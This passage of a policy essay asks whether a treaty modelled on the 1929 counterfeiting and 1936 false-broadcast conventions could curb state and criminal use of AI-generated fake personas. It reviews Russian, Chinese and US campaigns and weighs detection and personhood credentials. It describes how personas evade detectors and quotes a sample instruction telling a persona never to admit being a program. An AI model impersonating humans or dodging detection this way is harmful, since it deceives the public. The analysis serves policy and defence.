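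Sims is inferring motives that neither government has confirmed. But the inference is plausible, and Cambodia had other reasons to leave the industry alone. Asia Times gives an estimate of $12.5 billion for cybercrime in Cambodia in 2023, more than a quarter the size of the country's economy.

Chinese police formally arrested Chen on 6 July 2026, according to *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* (Zhang, 2026). Prosecutors dropped a charge of concealing criminal proceeds and added charges of copyright infringement and intentional injury, which can carry the death penalty. *Documentary discloses the moments when hoods removed* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Cambodia also sent China two of his alleged associates, Li Xiong in April and Liu Ren in June. But a Chinese trial may do little for the American victims, who won't hear the evidence in an American court.

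A suppression convention would probably not have changed much here. Even if it had given Cambodia a clear legal basis for sending Chen to the United States, Cambodia would have met a duty to extradite or prosecute by sending him to China, which also had a claim to try him. Such treaties generally let the country holding a suspect choose between competing requests.

### Whose victims count

China has convicted far more people from the scam centres than these few extraditions suggest. *Chinese courts crack down on telecom fraud linked to northern Myanmar* (Cao, 2026) reports that by the end of 2025 Chinese courts had sentenced more than 41,000 people in such cases. In October 2026 courts in Fujian sentenced three leaders of the Wei family's gang to death and three other people to life in prison. *China sentences 3 from northern Myanmar telecom fraud ring to death* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that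 the gang had its own militia and kept armed control over its compounds in Kokang, a Myanmar region bordering China. An extradition request to Myanmar's government would have achieved little while that militia held the area.

These numbers come from Chinese state media. Other countries could not easily copy the method, because few have such influence over their neighbours and many would refuse to send a suspect to a country where he might be executed. Lawfare reports that outrage in China drives the campaign. Gangs have less to fear from China if they stop cheating Chinese people, and Lawfare reports that the campaign may lead scammers to target Americans instead.

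Equal penalties for forging foreign money made sense to the delegates of 1929 partly because their own citizens often used that money. Most fraud laws also protect foreigners on paper, but a scam compound that cheats only foreigners brings money into the host country and doesn't harm the country's voters. A treaty clause requiring equal penalties would not give the local police a reason to raid it.

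The United States can still catch suspects who travel. In October 2026 the Netherlands extradited Zheng Zhao, a Chinese national, to California, where prosecutors accuse him of taking part in a cryptocurrency fraud run from Cambodian scam centres. Prosecutors have identified 174 American victims, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Extradited for Alleged Role in Multimillion-Dollar Cryptocurrency Scam* (2026). More than $36.9 million of the victims' money went to a Bahamas bank account. Zhao and others allegedly had the bank convert it into cryptocurrency and send it to a wallet controlled from Cambodia. Whoever controlled that wallet may still be there.

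## State-run personas and the 1936 treaty on false broadcasts

Governments have little reason to surrender people who run fake accounts on their orders. Investigators and journalists have traced such accounts to Russia and the United States, and leaked documents suggest that a Chinese company has built them too. A treaty on AI impersonation would be much weaker without these three countries.

### Fake people from three countries

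In July 2024 the US Justice Department seized two domains that Russian operatives had allegedly used to register 968 accounts on the social network X. The FBI traced the software behind the accounts to a top editor at RT, a Russian state news outlet, according to CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm*. The software used AI to create fictitious people in bulk and spread messages through them. The Justice Department said an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, led the group using it, with the Kremlin's approval and money.

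Dutch and Canadian agencies worked on the case with the Americans. The accounts spread misinformation in the United States, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Ukraine, according to Candid.Technology's *DOJ disrupts X AI bot farm spreading Russian misinformation*. The Justice Department announced no arrests and did not estimate how many people the accounts had persuaded. It based the seizure on sanctions law and money laundering law, not on the invention of 968 people. Sanctions barred the FSB from using American domain names, and the money laundering claim concerned the payment for them.

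The evidence about GoLaxy, a Beijing technology company, comes from a large leaked cache of what appear to be its internal documents, which researchers at Vanderbilt University described in August 2025. The Record reports that one researcher worked through the Mandarin by feeding it in chunks to a language model. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that GoLaxy used tools including a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to create personas that can mimic real people and adapt their messages to particular audiences.

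GoLaxy has close ties to the Chinese state, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the government controls the company. Defense One (2025) reports that a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 2010, and that it has run influence campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan. The researchers also found signs that it worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes an industry of such firms. In its account, the Communist Party wanted to control online discussion on a scale that its own institutions couldn't manage, so it turned to businesses.

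GoLaxy denied running a bot network when The New York Times asked about the documents. The documents give no reliable count of active personas, and they may exaggerate what GoLaxy can do, since companies write some of their papers to impress customers. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *The GoLaxy Documents* has put the material in a public archive, where other researchers can check it.

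In June 2024 Reuters reported that the US military had used fake accounts to discredit Sinovac, the Chinese vaccine that was the first Covid vaccine available in the Philippines. The campaign ran from 2020 to mid-2021. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched descriptions by former military officials, many of them posing as Filipinos. The military later expanded the campaign to tell Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that Chinese vaccines might contain pork gelatin.

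Reuters relied on former officials and contractors, and X's data also pointed to a coordinated campaign. X removed the accounts after Reuters asked about them. The Pentagon acknowledged the campaign and later admitted to Philippine officials that it had made missteps. Philippine senators opened an inquiry, but nobody faced charges.

People seem to have written the vaccine messages without generative AI, but the American military later showed interest in more advanced personas. In October 2024, The Intercept reported on a procurement document in which US special operations forces asked for technology to create convincing online users who don't exist, with faces, video and matching backgrounds. The document doesn't show that they have used such technology.

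### Few signs of persuasion

Nobody has published a good measurement of what any of these campaigns achieved. Vaccination in the Philippines was very slow in the first half of 2021, but supplies were short and a scandal over a dengue vaccine had already made many Filipinos distrustful. The fake accounts may have made this worse, and even a small effect would matter during a pandemic, but it would be nearly impossible to separate from the effects of the shortages and the scandal.

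Studies of earlier campaigns found little evidence of influence. In 2022 the research company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory examined a network of covert pro-Western accounts, some with computer-generated faces, which Meta later linked to people associated with the US military. Most posts received at most a handful of likes or shares, and only 19% of the accounts had more than 1,000 followers. A 2023 study by Gregory Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between Americans' exposure to posts from Russian accounts on Twitter before the 2016 election and changes in their attitudes or voting. Just 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of them were already strong Republicans.

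The Vanderbilt researchers accept that the older operations probably had limited impact. In an essay republished by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), they argue that generative AI has changed this, because propaganda can now slip into ordinary conversations unnoticed. This is plausible, and the 2016 results can't rule it out, since those accounts could not hold thousands of tailored conversations at once. But the GoLaxy documents describe what a system was meant to do, and don't show that it changed anyone's mind.

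The sample is also skewed, because researchers study the networks that somebody has caught, and clumsy personas are easier to catch than good ones.

### Defendants who never come to court

In 2018 the United States charged 13 Russians and three companies with conspiracy. One of the companies was the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg organisation behind the invented Americans. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens, and none of the 13 has stood trial in America.

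One of the companies, Concord Management and Consulting, which had allegedly financed the operation, did come to court. Through American lawyers, it pleaded not guilty and demanded to see the evidence. Prosecutors risked giving sensitive information about their methods to a Russian company with no employees in America to imprison and no assets there to seize. They dropped the charges in March 2020, shortly before the trial. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman behind Concord, said in 2022 that he had interfered in American elections and would continue to do so.

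The indictment still had some value because it described the operation in detail and made travel risky for the people it named. But to convict such defendants, a government has to disclose evidence, which may teach the other side how to avoid detection.

Even if a state had a foreign official in custody, immunity could block the prosecution. Government officials are generally immune from foreign courts for acts they perform in their official capacity. The International Law Commission's 2022 draft articles on this immunity make exceptions for torture, genocide and a few other grave crimes, but not for running fake accounts. The immunity has limits, since countries do prosecute foreign spies whom they catch on their own territory. But an officer who runs personas from an office in Moscow or Virginia never has to enter the country he targets.

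A private contractor is in a weaker position. He can claim immunity only by showing that he acted for a government, which may have hired him so that it could deny involvement. If he travels abroad, police in some countries could arrest him and a court could consider a request to extradite him. The request would probably fail on dual criminality, as in the example of the consultant in Copenhagen. His own government can also protect him by declining to investigate.

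Sanctions don't require a trial. The European Union sanctioned two Russian companies, Social Design Agency and Structura, in 2023 over a campaign that imitated the websites of Western news organisations, and the United States did the same in March 2024. That September the Justice Department seized 32 more domains and alleged that the same companies were still involved. Sanctions may have made it harder for the companies to buy services abroad, but evidently didn't stop the campaign. They also work badly against a firm whose main customer is its own government.

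Removing accounts is quicker. X voluntarily suspended the Russian bot accounts for breaking its terms of service, according to SiliconANGLE's *Justice Department seizes domains linked to Russian disinformation campaign* (2024). The Justice Department had only searched the accounts. When an account is suspended, its operators lose its followers and the history that makes an old account look genuine. But they can register new accounts the next day, and software that generates fake personas in bulk makes this easy.

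All these measures depend on someone finding the personas first. Axios reported in August 2025 that the American government was pulling back from exposing influence campaigns and warning the public about them. Other governments and private researchers can do some of this work, but few have the FBI's power to search accounts and seize domains.

### Does covert persuasion break international law?

A targeted country may have a claim against the other state even if it can never try the operators. It would first have to establish attribution by showing who ran the operation and that a state is legally responsible for it.

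A state is responsible for what its own agencies do, but it is responsible for a private company's conduct only if it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct. In 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the conduct, which even heavy funding does not prove. *Fake News and International Law* (Baade, 2018) concludes that most stories on the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik therefore could not be attributed to Russia. President Putin gave RT's editor-in-chief a medal for coverage of the Crimean conflict, but praising coverage does not make a state responsible for it.

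Under this test, Russia would be responsible for the Russian bots if an FSB officer ran them as part of his job, but someone would have to prove that he did. GoLaxy's closeness to the Chinese state would not make China responsible without evidence that officials ordered or controlled a particular campaign. The vaccine campaign is the easiest to attribute because the Pentagon admitted it.

Attribution matters only if the conduct was unlawful. The most relevant rule prohibits states from intervening in each other's affairs, but it applies only to coercion. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, defines coercion as an act designed to take away another state's freedom of choice. An invasion clearly meets that definition, but a state-run persona posting opinions about taxes doesn't appear to.

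Baade argues that lies can be coercive. People base decisions on facts, so someone who makes them believe a falsehood can make some options look impossible and others unavoidable. If voters wrongly believe that a candidate has committed a grave crime, the lie may decide their vote. In an election, voters make the state's decision, so deceiving them interferes directly with that decision. Baade considers the deception worse when its source is hidden, because the audience needs to know the source to judge whether a claim is trustworthy.

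Critics can reply that this stretches the meaning of "coercion". A deceived voter still chooses, and coercion usually involves pressure that its victim can feel. A minority of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* thought that a state must know it is being coerced. Baade answers that the most effective covert operations would then be lawful because they were well hidden. That is a good reason to want a different rule, but it doesn't show that states have accepted one. Baade concedes that no state practice seems to confirm his reading. Governments that run covert campaigns have an obvious reason to leave the law vague.

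Even Baade's rule has gaps. He thinks false news that crashes a stock market is not intervention, because no organ of the state has made a decision. By the same reasoning, the campaign against Sinovac might have been lawful if it only misled Filipinos about their own health, and unlawful if it tried to change which vaccines their government bought. This seems the wrong way to distinguish between lies about medicine.

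A larger gap is that the treaty does not cover true statements. In January 2016 Russian television reported a relative's claim that foreigners had abducted and assaulted a 13-year-old girl in Berlin. Phone data later showed that she had been at a friend's home. Sputnik accurately reported the police denial, but framed the case as a sign that refugees had made German cities dangerous. More than 700 people demonstrated outside the chancellor's office. Baade calls such coverage distorted rather than false, and considers it lawful because every news organisation selects facts and a ban would invite abuse.

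A synthetic persona can stay on the lawful side of this line if it quotes accurate figures and only its identity is false. The legal scholar Jens David Ohlin has proposed a rule that fits this case better, arguing that the Russian accounts of 2016 violated Americans' right of self-determination because foreigners secretly took part in a choice that belonged to the American people. On this theory, the false identity is the wrong, whether or not the posts are true. However, the theory covers elections much better than vaccines, and states have not adopted it either.

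If a state did win the argument, it could demand that the other state stop, correct any false statements and acknowledge the wrong. As with the North Korean supernotes, the complaining state would need a court with jurisdiction over both states.

### Radio and "moral disarmament"

The 1936 treaty avoids several of these problems. It does not mention coercion, and it makes governments responsible for private broadcasters as well as their own.

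One origin of the 1936 treaty on false broadcasts was a dispute over a circus on German radio. *Transnational Communication and Defamatory Speech* (Goldberg, 2006) describes the broadcast, in which clowns told anti-Polish jokes. Poland protested, and in 1931 the two countries agreed to keep their stations from broadcasting material that would harm good relations.

In September 1931 Poland sent other governments a memorandum on "moral disarmament", the idea that countries would not give up their weapons until their people stopped hating one another. The memorandum suggested punishing people who wrote false and tendentious reports and creating an international disciplinary tribunal for journalists, according to *The League of Nations and the Mass Media* (Nordenstreng and Seppä, 1986). Sweden had proposed a milder clause, under which states would try to suppress propaganda that obstructed the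 peaceful settlement of a crisis. A League committee sympathised but left the clause out because national press laws differed too much.

The World Disarmament Conference collapsed before it had properly considered the proposals on the press. The radio proposals survived, probably because governments already owned or licensed most European stations and were used to giving them instructions. Twenty-eight states signed a convention on broadcasting in Geneva on 23 September 1936, seven years after delegates had agreed on the counterfeiting treaty there.

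Its main duties appear in the text that the League of Nations published in 1937 under the title *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*:

- Article 1 requires states to stop broadcasts from their territory that harm international understanding by inciting people to act against another party's internal order or security.
- Article 2 requires them to ensure that broadcasts don't incite war against another party.
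- Article 3 requires them to stop broadcasts likely to harm "good international understanding" through statements that the people responsible know, or ought to know, are incorrect. States must also have incorrect statements of this kind corrected as soon as possible, even if the error comes to light only afterwards.
- Article 4 requires them to ensure that stations check information about international relations before broadcasting it, especially in a crisis.

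Article 6 requires governments to give suitable instructions to their own stations and to put matching conditions into the charters or licences of other stations. Article 7 sends unresolved disputes to arbitration or a court.

Suppose a station in one treaty country broadcasts a false report that a neighbouring government has poisoned a river. The neighbour has to show that the station should have known the report was false and that the report was likely to damage relations, but not that officials ordered it or that it coerced anyone. The station's government must then stop the broadcasts and get the station to correct them.

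The convention did not prohibit opinions. In July 1937 Viscount Cranborne, who had signed it for Britain, told Parliament that Articles 3 and 4 did not affect "the right of propaganda" and prohibited only falsehoods on questions of fact (Hansard, 1937). Baade likewise thinks Article 3 covers false news but not distorted news.

### The broadcasters who stayed away

The convention came into force in April 1938, and 22 states joined it before or during the Second World War, including Britain, France, India and Australia. Germany, Japan and Poland never signed. The Italian delegation took a prominent part in the conference, but Italy withdrew it shortly before the signing, as Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936) reported. The Soviet Union signed but did not ratify. The United States stayed out because of its constitutional protection of free speech.

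Radio propaganda from Germany and Italy was then causing the most concern. Critics observed that the countries likely to ratify would not have made such broadcasts anyway. The historian Philip Taylor, whom Goldberg quotes, thought the absence of Germany and Italy made the convention "virtually meaningless".

The convention also caused trouble for Britain, which took it seriously. Article 4 worried the Foreign Office, which did not want to appear to censor BBC news. Yet during the Munich crisis of 1938 and afterwards, Britain planned to broadcast to Germany through Radio Luxembourg, which some historians consider a breach. That is debatable, because the convention mostly created duties between its parties and Germany wasn't one. Still, Britain had found a reason for covert propaganda soon after promising honest broadcasting.

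No state seems to have enforced the convention. Baade found no case in which anyone had applied it, and Sweden appears to be the only country that put it into national law after the war. In 1954 the UN General Assembly asked for a draft protocol against unfair attacks and slanders on other peoples. The UN prepared and circulated one, but no further action followed.

### Moscow joins, four states leave

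Interest in the convention revived in the 1980s for reasons that had little to do with accuracy. Western stations such as Radio Free Europe were broadcasting to the Soviet bloc in its own languages, and Moscow jammed many of them. The Soviet Union submitted its ratification in October 1982, 46 years after signing, and its allies East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary joined in 1984. An internal East German paper, which Baade found in the archives, called the convention an important instrument in the struggle for a new international information order and said East Germany would not need to change any of its laws.

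The new members made sure nobody could test this in court. The United Nations' *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* records that the Soviet Union rejected compulsory arbitration and judicial settlement and kept the right to take "any measures" to protect its interests. Britain objected because the two reservations together would let Moscow decide for itself that a broadcast was false and then jam it.

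Four Western states left the convention. The Netherlands gave notice on 10 October 1982, France in April 1984, Australia in May 1985 and Britain that July. Baade interprets the French, Australian and British withdrawals as a reaction to the Soviet ratification. This is convincing for Britain, whose government complained in Parliament about the jamming of the BBC two months before it left (Hansard, 1985). It is less certain for France, which said that its new broadcasting law of 1982 did not appear compatible with the convention. The Dutch notice reached the UN 18 days before the Soviet ratification, so it can't have been a response to the ratification itself.

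In August 1985 the United States welcomed the withdrawals from the convention, which it called "singularly ineffective." It accused communist states of refusing arbitration while claiming a right to jam broadcasts, and thought the withdrawals would promote the free flow of information.

The western governments had good reason to object, because a duty to stop false broadcasts gives censors a respectable legal argument, particularly if no court can decide what is false. Critics of Russia's proposed protocol to the UN cybercrime convention now make much the same objection.

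### Controlling a territory or punishing a crime

The counterfeiting convention of 1929 obliges states to punish forgers, while the broadcasting convention obliges them to control what leaves their territory. The broadcasting convention's approach has an advantage against state-run personas. The convention expressly covers government stations, and a complaining state doesn't need to arrest anyone or trace an order to a ministry. This approach would also prevent a government from excusing itself by saying a contractor had acted alone.

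But it demands much more control over speech. A government in 1936 could write conditions into the licences of a few radio stations. To do the same for social media, a government today would have to supervise millions of users or make the platforms do so. "Good international understanding" is also a vaguer standard than the list of forgery offences, and a judge can check a suspicious banknote against a genuine one more easily than a news story against the truth. States negotiating a new treaty to ban propaganda as such would first have to agree on what it is, and Gillich (2025) notes that it has no uniform definition.

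Unlike the 1929 treaty, the broadcasting convention creates no shared crime, provides for no extradition and sets up no central offices. A government can stop a broadcast to help a neighbour, but the convention gives it no new way to investigate the people behind the broadcast.

A later treaty tried to avoid both policing and attribution. Under the 1953 Convention on the International Right of Correction, a state that considers a foreign news report false or distorted may send its own version to the member states where the report appeared, even if the report came from a country outside the treaty. Those member states must pass the reply to the news media, whatever they think of the facts. This is much safer for free speech, because no private publisher has to print the reply. But the treaty applies only to reports by correspondents and news agencies, so it would not cover a fake persona,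 such as an invented pensioner. In 2018 it had only 17 parties, and none had used it.

More than thirty states still belong to the broadcasting convention, including Russia, which continues the Soviet Union's membership. Baade argues that the convention extends to the internet, because its purpose was to deal with technology that carries information directly to people in other countries. Goldberg leaves the question open. Even on Baade's reading, the convention would not apply to the campaigns described here, because none of the seven countries that the Russian bots targeted is a party, nor are China, the United States or the Philippines.

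Estonia, however, is a party to the treaty. If a bot network in St Petersburg told Estonians that their government had secretly agreed to send conscripts to Ukraine, Estonia could demand that Russia stop the posts and correct the lie, without proving who had paid for them. Russia could reply that the posts came from somewhere else, or that they were true. Because of the Soviet reservation, Estonia could not take the dispute to a court unless Russia agreed. If the bots posted only accurate heating prices, Estonia would have to argue that a false name alone was the kind of incorrect statement the delegates of 1936 had in mind.

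## What carries over from money to personas

To test how much of the counterfeiting regime would work for AI personas, the draft treaty below follows the 1929 convention but replaces forged money with undisclosed synthetic personas. Most of its clauses would help police catch a caller who uses a fake person to steal money, but far fewer would help against someone whose four hundred invented citizens only argue about politics.

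### A trial treaty

Article numbers refer to the 1929 convention. "Workable only for fraud" means that a clause would work only when someone uses the persona to take another person's money.

| Function in 1929 | Counterpart for personas | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition (Article 2): notes and coins in legal circulation | An invented human being whom software presents as real | Workable only for fraud | Fraud law needs only a lie and a loss; a persona law must decide how much human involvement makes an account human |
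| Offences (Article 3): making, passing, importing, taking part | Running personas, ordering them or knowingly supplying accounts for them | Workable only for fraud | Nearly every country punishes theft by deceit; hardly any punishes an invented identity alone |
| Intent (Article 3): "fraudulent" | Intent to make people believe a human is speaking | Workable | The operator's instructions to the software often record it |
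| Tools (Article 3): "peculiarly adapted" instruments | Software for running false people | Workable only for fraud | A kit for swindlers has no honest market; most other persona software does |
| Equal protection (Article 5) | A state that bans personas aimed at its own public also bans those aimed at foreigners | Workable | The state only extends a law it already has |
| Extradition (Articles 8–10) | Running personas becomes an extraditable crime | Workable only for fraud | Most disclosure laws carry only fines, and a state can call a campaign political |
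| Central offices (Articles 12–15) | National units exchange account names, payment trails and server details | Workable | Police can share these without a common crime, though no state will report its own operations |
| Specimens (Article 14) | Samples of genuine people | Unworkable | An invented person has no original, and a library of real faces and voices would help forgers |
| Seizure (Article 11) | Confiscating the persona and its software | Unworkable | The operator can keep a copy in another country |

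The definition is hard to write because a campaign can combine AI with human workers. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper about African politics, argues that such mixtures are more likely than fully automated operations, since effective campaigns still depend on people with local networks. Suppose the woman hires a student in country B to read each post, correct the slang and publish it. A human now supervises the account, though he isn't the retired nurse he claims to be. A treaty that bans only accounts no human supervises would therefore miss this one, while a treaty that bans every account with a false identity would also outlaw pen names.

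Intent is easier to prove than it was in 1929. An operator has to tell the software whom to play, and an instruction such as "You are Marta, a retired nurse, and you never admit to being a program" is good evidence that he wanted people to think she was real. But the Geneva delegates also used intent to keep harmless forgeries out of their treaty, by tying that intent to illicit profit. An intention to pass a program off as human doesn't separate the harmless cases from the rest. A psychologist testing whether volunteers can spot a bot has that intention, and so does a satirist whose invented politician is funnier while nobody is quite sure whether he is real. A treaty on AI impersonation could exempt anyone who reveals the deception soon afterwards. This exemption would cover both of them but be of little use to a propagandist, who usually needs people to keep believing in his personas.

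The equal protection clause carries over surprisingly well. It would require South Korea to apply its election offence to a man in Seoul who made realistic AI videos for a Danish campaign, even if Denmark had no similar law. The clause would not have helped South Korea against the consultant in Copenhagen, because Denmark has no such offence. But as more countries passed laws for their own benefit, each new law would also protect the others. States have less reason to accept the clause than they had in 1929, though, because a fake voter in Seoul harms few Danes, while forged French notes also cheated Belgians.

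### Why forged money is more vulnerable

Jean Nepote, a former head of Interpol, wrote in *Counterfeiting* that issuing money became a ruler's monopoly and a symbol of power. Every banknote therefore has an issuer who can tell whether it is genuine and has a reason to complain if it isn't. Under Article 7 of the text that the U.S. State Department printed, a government whose money had been forged could join a trial abroad as a civil party if the law there allowed civil parties.

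People have no issuer in this sense. A population register could confirm that no retired nurse called Marta lives at a certain address, but that would prove little, because many real people post under invented names. There is also no obvious party to take the issuer's place at the trial. B's voters are too numerous, and the personas may be criticizing B's government.

Seizure also works better against counterfeit money than against AI personas. When police confiscate a forger's notes and plates, he has to make new ones. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains, notes that duplicating an agent's capabilities costs almost nothing. If police seize the woman's server, they take one copy of Marta, but other copies may still exist.

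The lack of couriers probably matters even more. Counterfeiters need couriers they can trust, and European police hurt them most by arresting those couriers. The woman doesn't need couriers because a social media company distributes her posts without knowing what they are. But she does need accounts, and a platform can demand a phone number or other proof for each one. If the persona business has a similar weak point, it is account registration, which is controlled by platforms, not police.

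Bans on counterfeiting tools carry over to personas only in part, because persona software has lawful uses. According to *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024), laws aimed at a technology instead of its misuse inevitably cover too much. The paper makes an exception for prescription narcotics, which have so few desirable uses that regulating all of them does little harm. A forger's plate also fits that exception, but even a program that manages hundreds of invented characters could have honest buyers, such as game studios. A treaty could therefore safely ban only kits built or sold for fraud.

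### Can anyone tell a persona from a person?

People are bad at telling AI from humans online, where they have nothing like a banknote's watermark to check. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a study in which 4,600 participants could not recognise self-descriptions written by a language model. In another study, judges compared a human with a model instructed to act human, and 73% of the time they picked the model as the human. Guessing would have produced 50%, so the judges found the model more convincing than the real people. Puzzles meant to keep programs out no longer do so reliably. One program solves every challenge in the well-known reCAPTCHAv2 system, with no more attempts than a person needs.

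Software can search for patterns that no reader would notice. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues explain in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that detectors usually look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. This caught older bots that copied and pasted their messages. AI personas can vary their slang, faces and posting times, and their operators can train them to imitate a genuine grassroots campaign. Schroeder and colleagues expect a continuing arms race in which detectors make attacks more expensive but never stop them all. Any published error rate would therefore go out of date quickly, since a detector that catches nine in ten of this year's personas may do much worse once operators have tested new ones against it.

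Even a good detector would wrongly flag many humans. Porcelli reports Meta's estimate that about 4% of its monthly active users are false accounts. Suppose another platform has a million accounts, 40,000 of them false, and its detector catches 90% of the false accounts and wrongly flags 3% of the real ones (both rates are invented). It would flag 36,000 false accounts and 28,800 real ones, so about 44% of flagged accounts would belong to humans.

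This might be good enough for deciding which accounts should provide more proof. It would be a terrible basis for a criminal investigation, because the police would have to look into the private affairs of 28,800 innocent people to identify them. Some groups would also be wrongly flagged more often than others, since real campaigners who all start posting in the same week look a lot like a swarm. Their opponents could then cite the detector as evidence that they are bots.

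Watermarks avoid some of this guesswork, but they go on the artificial text or picture, whereas a banknote's watermark goes on the genuine note. The marks that the EU requires should identify much of the AI content that is made honestly. But a propagandist has good reason to remove the mark, or to download a model and run it without one. So a missing watermark is not evidence that a human wrote something.

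Content provenance marks genuine files by attaching a signed record of the camera or program that made them. This can help show that a newspaper's photograph of a minister is genuine. It helps ordinary users much less, because most of their genuine pictures have no such record. A persona that only writes also doesn't need a photograph.

### Proof that a human is there

Personhood credentials come closer to the central bank's method. They prove that an account belongs to a human and ideally limit how many accounts each person can have. World, a private project that scans irises, says it has verified about 18 million people. Another project, Idena, tested all its members at the same moment so that nobody could take the test twice, but people who wanted to control multiple accounts rented members' keys.

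The European Union may soon provide a much larger system. Its member states have to offer residents a digital identity wallet by December 2026, containing identity data that each state issues once per person. Porcelli proposes using these wallets without telling websites who their visitors are:

1. The wallet shows the person's identity data to an issuer, a service that has registered to receive it.
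2. The issuer signs a limited number of digital tokens without being able to see them.
3. The person's browser gives one token to each website that asks, and the website checks the signature.

The website learns only that somebody with valid identity data vouches for the visitor. Even together, the issuer and the website can't identify the visitor from the tokens, although the timing of visits and the visitor's network address may give clues.

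The design doesn't show that a human wrote anything, because a person may let a program use the tokens or may publish pages that a machine wrote. But it could limit how many identities each person has. If everyone could have only one identity on a platform, the woman would need four hundred people to lend her theirs. Like a counterfeiter, she would then risk one of them going to the police.

That limit does not exist yet. The current plans for the wallets let a user create several pseudonyms for the same service, and delete one to get another, so Porcelli's design limits tokens per pseudonym, not per person. The European Commission has discussed pseudonyms with a fixed limit per person as a defence against troll farms, but the current technical design doesn't support them.

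A government issues the identity data, so it could invent four hundred citizens with valid papers instead of renting identities. Porcelli's remedy for a dishonest issuer is to remove it from the list that websites trust. Websites would not have to prove which ministry was responsible. But if it were the country's only issuer, removing it would also exclude the real citizens who depended on it.

Any check on false identities also affects people with good reasons to hide. A rule requiring real names would expose a dissident in B who speaks through an AI-generated face and voice. A token would not give the website her name, but if B's government ran the issuer, it would know which citizens collected tokens and could stop her from getting more by cancelling her identity data. Refugees and others without recognised papers might never get a token. Platforms should therefore accept tokens as one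 way of earning trust but not demand them from everyone who wants to speak.

A criminal ban puts the dissident in a worse position, because the easiest way to show she is a real person is to tell the police who she is. The treaty could reduce this danger by applying only to someone who runs, say, fifty or more personas, and by making the prosecutor prove the number. Few dissidents or satirists need that many, and a campaign with ten would rarely do much harm. B's government could still accuse the dissident of belonging to a larger network, so courts abroad would have to remain free to refuse extradition.

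### When bans on private conduct succeed

In *Global prohibition regimes* (1990), the political scientist Ethan Nadelmann examines how states came to ban activities such as piracy, slavery, counterfeiting and aircraft hijacking around the world. He identifies two main reasons for creating such bans. Countries find that they can't stop a cross-border activity alone or in pairs, and people come to regard it as wrong, for reasons that range from religious belief to fear. A ban's success also depends on factors such as how committed states are to it, how much they spend on it and how vulnerable the activity is to enforcement.

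Nadelmann describes a typical sequence of four or five stages, which the blog post *Nadelman* (2008) quotes at length. At first, most societies consider the activity legitimate in some circumstances, and governments often take part in it. Then campaigners, whom Nadelmann calls moral entrepreneurs, persuade people that it is evil. They then demand that every state criminalize it and sign a treaty against it. If they succeed, police around the world begin to enforce the ban, and sometimes the activity becomes rare.

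Counterfeiting was already far along this sequence when the delegates met in 1929, and for the euro it has probably reached the last stage. Personas are between the first and second stages, because governments use them while Dennett, Harari and others try to make them disreputable.

According to Nadelmann, successful bans usually target an activity that crosses borders and resemble the criminal law of the states that dominate international society. Personas cross borders easily, but the United States, China and the European Union have no general criminal law against them that other countries could copy.

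Personas are also harder for police to reach. A hijacked aircraft has to land somewhere, and most forged notes eventually reach a bank, but the woman's personas may never touch anything that B's police control. Nadelmann thought technology could change how vulnerable a crime was to enforcement, and a working limit on accounts per person might make impersonation easier to police. But that would give the new enforcement power mainly to platforms.

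Government involvement in AI impersonation doesn't necessarily rule out a ban. States once protected pirates and slave traders too, and later helped to suppress them. The theory therefore allows for a ban on personas but doesn't predict one. It also gives a reason for caution, because states that refuse to conform can badly weaken a ban and are hard to bring into line.

### Why open and closed countries disagree

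A state has a reason to join a treaty if the harm it avoids outweighs the value of the operations it gives up. *The Political Economy of International Prohibition Regimes* (2021), a book on drugs and small arms, takes a related approach by explaining cooperation through states' incentives in negotiation. A small example shows how the calculation might work for personas.

In this hypothetical example, the world has two countries. Openland has free media and allows foreign platforms, so foreign personas reach its voters easily. Closedland blocks most foreign platforms but runs many personas abroad. All the numbers are invented and measure yearly harm or benefit in the same units.

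| | Openland | Closedland |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from the other government's personas | 100 | 10 |
| Harm from private operators in the other country | 20 | 10 |
| Value of its own government's personas | 30 | 60 |
| Result of a treaty that covers everyone | 120 − 30 = **+90** | 20 − 60 = **−40** |
| Result of a treaty that exempts governments | **+20** | **+10** |

If the treaty covers everyone and works perfectly, Openland gains 90 and Closedland loses 40, so Closedland refuses to join. Joining alone would require Openland to give up its own operations and get nothing in return, so it stays out too. If the treaty exempts governments, both countries join, but it prevents only 30 of the 140 units of harm, about 21%.

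Openland could offer Closedland a trade concession in return for signing the treaty. Openland's gain of 90 is more than twice Closedland's loss, so a concession worth 50 would leave both better off. But Closedland would do even better if it took the concession, signed the treaty and continued its operations in secret. Those operations are worth 60, so if Closedland has a 10% chance of being caught in a given year, the penalty would have to exceed 600 to deter cheating. Attribution matters so much because a smaller penalty is enough when exposure is more likely.

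With money, nearly every state is in a better position than Openland. Such a state gains nothing from forging foreign currency, so it gives up very little under a treaty. North Korea was closer to Closedland, since few foreigners would have bothered to forge its currency.

The example oversimplifies by treating each country as if it had a single interest. Schroeder and colleagues point out that domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information, and may not want to restrict tools that help their own campaigns. The treaty would benefit Openland's voters but might not benefit the ministers who have to sign it.

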